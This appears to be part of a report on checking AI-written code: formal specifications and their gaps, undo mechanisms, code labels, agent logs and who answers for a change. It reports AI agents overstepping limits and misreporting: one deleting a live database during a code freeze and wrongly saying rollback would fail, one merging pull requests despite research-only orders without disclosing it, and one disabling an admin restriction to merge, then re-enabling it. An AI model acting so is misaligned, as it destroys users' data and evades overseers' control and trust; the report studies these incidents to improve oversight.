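A published standard gives a prover something precise to work from, but most programming tasks start from a vague request. To study this gap, Ma and colleagues wrote formal specifications and proofs for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, then tested Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help.

| What the agent had | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
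| The problem description | 85.0% |
| The description and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The description and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The description, a verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The agent did no better when it wrote its own specification, but it did much better with a correct one. Part of that gain may come from extra information, since the pipeline that wrote the correct specifications had access to the real fix and the hidden tests, although it screened out specifications that gave the fix away.

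In a separate experiment, only 56% of the specifications the agent wrote passed an audit by other models. Most of the rest were accurate about the functions they described but covered too little of what the task required, so a program could meet the specification and still fail the task.

The same audit method shows what the tests had missed. Auditors looked for inputs on which the agent's patch behaved differently from the real fix, and only 58.2% of the unaided agent's 500 patches both passed the tests and survived. Almost a third of the patches that passed the tests therefore failed the audit. (The paper's figure of about a quarter is a share of all 500 problems.)

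Experts also leave gaps in specifications. IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny, carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Silva and colleagues recount that other researchers disabled the code that discards repeated requests, and the system still passed verification. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports an encoder for post-quantum cryptography that was correct for only one of its settings. The proof was sound, but nobody had specified the other settings. People can catch these faults only with weaker checks, such as known test cases, exchanges with other software and reading the specification.

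### Checking the specification itself

One way to test a specification is to look for a wrong program that satisfies it, as the useless sorting program did. Silva and colleagues automated this in a tool called DafnyCert, which applies mutation testing to specifications. It makes small changes to a program, keeps the changed versions that Dafny still accepts, and searches for an input on which one of them gives a different answer from the original.

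One method in their data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. The method's specification required only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the method with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462. Anyone can see the difference by running both programs, without reading any logic.

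DafnyCert can also show that a specification has no such gap. It uses Dafny to try to prove, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must give the same output. In DafnyCert, a specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more.

Of the 3,910 specifications in the study, 85% were weak. One of the two benchmarks that supplied them had labelled many of the weak ones strong. In its single-method files, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak.

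Sometimes a specification should be weak. A specification for finding the shortest route, for example, should allow either of two equally short routes. A strong specification can still be wrong. "Delete an account exactly when its last_login date is more than two years old" allows only one result for each account, but it deletes the accounts of people who uploaded pictures yesterday if they last logged in more than two years ago.

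Other checks catch different faults. Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject the code as it was before the fix, because a specification that accepts the reported bug is too weak. They also had models look for correct behaviour that a specification would forbid. A precondition that no input can satisfy is especially misleading, because any claim about all permitted inputs is trivially true when no input is permitted. DafnyCert checks for this by adding a false claim at the end. If Dafny can prove that claim, the assumptions contradict one another.

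None of these checks can establish whether a specification matches what the user wanted. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that only the user can confirm this, so the specification should read as much like ordinary language as possible.

Examples can help people check a general rule. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives one for a function that removes duplicates, which should turn the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4. Many people would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, with one 2 kept, and the example makes the difference easy to see. Like tests, examples cover only a few inputs, so they should not replace the rule.

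A tool for the photo company could compare two readings of "inactive" and show the developer an account that is inactive under one but not the other, such as one whose last sign-in was three years ago and whose last upload was yesterday. The developer could then decide, without learning Dafny, whether the job should delete that account.

### What a proof leaves out

Code runs on hardware and alongside other software, and a proof covers these only as far as somebody has modelled them. OSS-Verify relies on a mathematical description of RISC-V processors and of Linux programs that do one thing at a time. If the description is wrong, the proof may not apply to a real machine. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more common. Both projects verify the compiled program,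 so nobody has to trust the compiler.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof hadn't covered the runtime. Checkers can also have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) links to an account of a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, the kind of fault that can let a checker accept a false proof. Solvers are larger than kernels and harder to trust. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified checkers for solvers' answers, so users of Verus no longer had to trust its solver for the code tested.

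Most specifications don't mention speed. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which agents replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications when they could change the code, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a proof that a compression program always restores the original data, a property that would also hold for a program that never made anything smaller.

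Some qualities are hard or impossible to express in logic. Ma and colleagues could not write useful specifications for 22 of 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, mostly because the fix only renamed or moved code. Such changes can make a program easier to maintain without affecting its output. Logic also can't determine whether two years is a fair time to wait before deleting someone's photographs.

### Will cheaper proofs make verification ordinary?

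In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that models will soon write proofs without human help, which would remove most of the cost of formal verification. Kleppmann adds that people save little time with generated code if they have to review it carefully by hand, whereas they could use proved code without looking at it.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that AI makes far more verification worth attempting. They cite the head of Claude Code, who used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise part of Anthropic's software and got 16 pull requests fixing bugs. But they argue that such a run finds bugs without establishing that the code is correct, because the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model of the system. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the results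 of Ma and colleagues support their argument. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious. It describes verification as resource-intensive even for programs under 200,000 lines and recommends investing in other defences too.

The work of 2026 supports Kleppmann's prediction about the cost of proofs more than the idea that nobody will have to look at the code. Proofs that software never crashes could well become routine, because the same claim suits almost every library. Proofs of what software does are most practical where a stable standard exists, as in compression and cryptography. The photo company's rules change whenever it sells a new kind of account, so somebody has to update the specification each time.

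A person can leave the proof to the checker and can often skip the specifications of a program's internal parts. In the xv6 project, Rocq would reject the proof of the main theorem if the agents had written incompatible specifications for different parts of the system. But someone has to read the main theorem, every definition it uses, its preconditions and axioms, and the description of the machine it assumes.

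For the deletion job, the theorem might be a single sentence: "The job deletes an account only if the account is inactive." The reader would have to look up the definition of "inactive", where they would find last_login. They should also notice that "only if" would allow a job that never deletes anything.

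## Limits, records and responsibility

Tests, reviews and proofs all leave some chance that the account-deletion job is wrong. The photo company can still depend on the job if a mistake would be easy to undo.

### How much checking an undo button replaces

The company can compare its options by expected loss:

expected loss = (chance of an error × cost of the error) + cost of checking

Suppose the job has a 10% chance of a serious error if nobody checks it. A quick review costs $200 in staff time and lowers the chance to 5%. A thorough check, with a colleague's tests and a run on a copy of the database, costs $2,000 and lowers the chance to 1%.

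If the job deletes pictures immediately, an error costs $500,000 in compensation and lost customers. The job could instead close the account, hide its pictures and delete them 30 days later. An error that somebody notices within those 30 days would then cost about $5,000, mostly for staff to reopen accounts.

| Check | Permanent deletion | 30-day delay, every error noticed in time | 30-day delay, one error in five noticed too late |
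|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $500 | $10,400 |
| Quick review | $25,200 | $450 | $5,400 |
| Thorough check | $7,000 | $2,050 | $3,040 |

If deletion is permanent, the thorough check is easily the best choice. If deletion is delayed and customers complain promptly, the thorough check costs more than it saves, and a quick review is enough. But the thorough check becomes worthwhile if more than about 8% of errors go unnoticed for 30 days. That could easily happen here, because the job selects customers who seldom sign in. The company could email them before closing their accounts, so that more object in time.

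A staged release also limits the damage, because the company applies a change to a few users first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. If a job may close at most 100 accounts a night, a week of mistakes affects no more than 700 customers. If 1% of the accounts it chooses are wrong, there is a 63% chance that the first night's 100 include at least one mistake, but staff have to check the list to find it.

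Backups help only if the agent can't delete them and staff have practised restoring them. Even then, restoring last night's copy of the whole database would lose every picture uploaded since. A delay on each account is therefore a better way to undo this mistake.

Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a software company that relies more generally on limiting the damage from failures. Its merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write most of its new code, and incidents rose roughly in proportion. Honeycomb now accepts that there will be more failures and aims to make each one easy to contain. Each incident would have to do about 60% less damage for the total to stay the same.

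### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where people build software by instructing an agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

The project was under a code freeze, an order to change nothing in the live system. The agent still had access to the live database, so nothing enforced the order. Replit later began separating development databases from live ones automatically, which would also stop the photo company's agent from testing its job on real accounts.

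People need to know how to undo an agent's work without asking the agent. Replit had a way to undo the damage, but Lemkin nearly didn't use it because the agent responded that a rollback would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Vanlightly, an engineer who wrote about the incident, says Lemkin performed the rollback anyway and got the data back.

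An instruction failed in a similar way at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. *Who Approved This?*, by the company's technical lead (Manji, 2026), describes an agent that was told to do research and take no action, but merged two pull requests and did not disclose this in its report. Of 45 standing corrections written for the company's agents that autumn, software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 existed only as text.

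The Financial Times linked an outage to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, but Amazon disputes how far AI was to blame. According to GeekWire, Amazon attributed the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same problem could have happened with any tool or by hand. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Tighter permissions would have helped whichever account is right.

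### Labels on AI-written code

If a mistake gets through, people will want to know where the code came from. The simplest record is a label saying that AI helped write it, but projects disagree about what the label is for.

Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, discussed AI at a 2025 summit, and the project later required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the policy came out with Linux 7.0. In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag because not everyone used it, it gave AI companies free advertising, and it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information.

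Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026), a senior maintainer, replied that he used the tag to decide how to review a patch and did not care which model it named. Corbet (2026) then circulated a compromise, *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, which shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before accepting patches.

The compromise ended in October, when developers agreed to remove the requirement, according to a news report quoted in *Corporate Linux* (2026) by LPAR, a critical blog. They suggested putting the information in the cover letter, which reviewers read but which usually stays out of the code's permanent history. This serves Kroah-Hartman's purpose, but LPAR objects that if defects turn up later, it will be hard to tell whether AI wrote the faulty code.

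Other projects have no common practice either. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies from open-source projects and organisations and found that about 49% required contributors to disclose AI use. Some projects require a tag in the code's history, while one popular Python library tells contributors to remove any tag that names an AI as co-author. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that many rules apply only to "significant" or "meaningful" AI use, without defining those terms.

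A missing AI label is poor evidence that a person wrote the code. At Bashi AI, 428 of 786 merged pull requests came from Manji's account without any AI marker. Session records existed for 342 of these, and they showed that an agent had opened 330 of the 342.

It is also unclear how much labeling a change as AI-written affects its review. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. If some uncertainty remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, while 19% would block a human-written one. But in an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a label had no clear effect on which changes developers accepted. Reviewers may overestimate how differently they treat AI-written changes, or labels may matter more in a project they know than in an experiment.

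### Logs, and evidence attached to a change

A log of the agent's actions gives a reviewer more information than a label does. According to *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026), the log directly shows which agent, model and instruction produced a change, and partly shows why the agent made each edit and what it checked afterwards. It can't provide specialised expertise, such as knowing that some customers pay for storage and never sign in.

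Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined the logs of 45 coding-agent sessions. They divided the sessions into episodes, each beginning with a person's message to the agent. In an estimated 23% (95% confidence interval, 17% to 36%) of the episodes in which the agent edited code, the code had no independent check after the last edit. A reviewer could send such changes back before reading them.

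Logs also create risks and extra work. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions, so a company has to protect its logs as carefully as its passwords. It also has to save them, because Claude Code deletes session records after about 30 days and a customer may not notice that a picture is missing for a year.

Few reviewers will read a whole log, so several researchers propose attaching a short list of evidence to each change. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), each record contains a claim, the thing it concerns, the exact version, who or what verified it, the result and the time. A task can close only when every required claim has passed on the current version. For the deletion job, the list might look like this:

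| Claim | Basis | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inactive" means no sign-ins, uploads or payments for two years | Customer support manager's written decision | Current | Confirmed by a person |
| The job keeps paying customers' accounts | A colleague's test, run by the server | Current | Passed |
| Staff can reopen a closed account | Developer tried it | Previous | Out of date, repeat |
| No other code depends on the deleted records | Agent's summary | Current | Agent's claim only |

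The reviewer can skip to the last two rows. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a similar separation, in which a project treats an agent's account of its work as machine output until the contributor has checked and confirmed it. The contributor takes responsibility by confirming it.

The version column matters because evidence about one version may not hold for the next. On 14 October, an agent at Bashi AI merged a chain of seven pull requests into one another in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request, so six of the seven were merged with approvals for an earlier version, and their tests started only 8 to 11 minutes later. The merges caused no harm, because the tests passed and an engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main code.

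Software that records evidence can also be wrong. Two weeks earlier, a merge script at the company had recorded four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and no test run for the fourth had started before the merge. The script had read a general status instead of the result of the required test.

### Who answers for the change

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) argues that companies built their controls around having an author to question later, but no such author remains after an agent's session. Many projects therefore require a person to take responsibility for the agent's code.

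The Linux kernel project kept this rule when it dropped the label. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, where the contributor certifies the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids AI agents from adding that line. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. When an assistant finds and fixes a bug, the report must also list anything that nobody could build, test or reproduce.

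Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes banning AI tools. Of the open-source policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 83% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 15% forbid it. About two-thirds require a person to be closely involved, for example by understanding and testing the code. Some 43% explicitly make the contributor accountable, and none explicitly exempts the contributor.

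Naming a person responsible for a change gives the project someone to question and gives that person a reason to be careful. This addresses a concern of the practitioners in Rahman's survey, who were about twice as likely to pause a review over unclear ownership when AI had written the change (29% against 15%). Naming someone makes the code more likely to be right only if that person acts on the responsibility before the merge.

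Companies can choose who must approve code changes. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that an Amazon executive planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. In *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon said that it has no such requirement and that none of the outages behind the Financial Times report involved AI-written code.

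### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as Dhanorkar and colleagues note. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Writing software is not in itself a high-risk use, so this requirement does not mean that a person must approve each change a coding agent makes.

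The duty doesn't cover the account-deletion job either. The job applies a fixed rule and infers nothing, so it isn't an AI system under the Act, no matter who or what wrote it. Other laws still apply, including data protection law, since the job handles customers' personal pictures.

If the photo company asked its agent to build a model that ranks job applicants, that model would normally be high-risk, whether the agent or a person wrote the code. The oversight duty is about whether people can understand, override and stop the model while it is in use. It doesn't require them to read the code, though the Act has separate rules on risk management and testing during development. The high-risk rules take effect in stages.

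Dhanorkar and colleagues add that such frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice.

### A signature without time to review

If the signer has no time to review, a required signature may be only a formality that mostly determines who takes the blame. Suppose a senior engineer has two hours a day for approvals and a useful check takes 20 minutes. The engineer can check six changes a day, but if 40 arrive, each gets three minutes.

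Bashi AI's records show that an approval from a person's account may not have come from that person. The company was preparing for an audit of how it protects clients' data. From 3 October, GitHub blocked any merge into the main code without a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding automatic updates by a bot, all 263 merges in the next two weeks met this rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

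GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. Some passed on Manji's own decision and others were decisions Manji had left to an agent, but nobody recorded which were which. An auditor therefore could not have found out how many of the 71 merges lacked a human decision. In 57 of the merges, the change itself also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it.

The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts. One engineer described using agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checking the agents' findings and deciding what to post. The same engineer approved two changes on one condition. GitHub recorded these as plain approvals, and both changes were merged without the condition being met.

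Both engineers still thought review was valuable when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on a laptop although it had passed on the server. The case is small, and Manji, who wrote the study, manages the engineers. But it suggests that a signature is worth most when the signer has done something the automatic checks had not.

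By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, a signature warrants trust only if it is less likely to appear on bad code than on good code. A company could test this by planting faults in the code its signers review, as it could with its AI reviewers. If the signers approve nearly all of the faulty code, their signatures still identify someone to call when the job fails, but they aren't evidence that the code is good.

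Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and stating what an approval means. Manji would also let only people change the approval rules, because one of Bashi AI's agents had switched off a restriction on administrators, merged changes with its helper agents, and switched the restriction back on. Bashi AI had not yet adopted these measures when Manji described them.

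They would show who signed, but would not give the signer more time. The senior engineer could reserve the six checks for the changes hardest to undo. The company could release the other changes with limits and a tested rollback, and record that nobody had reviewed them.
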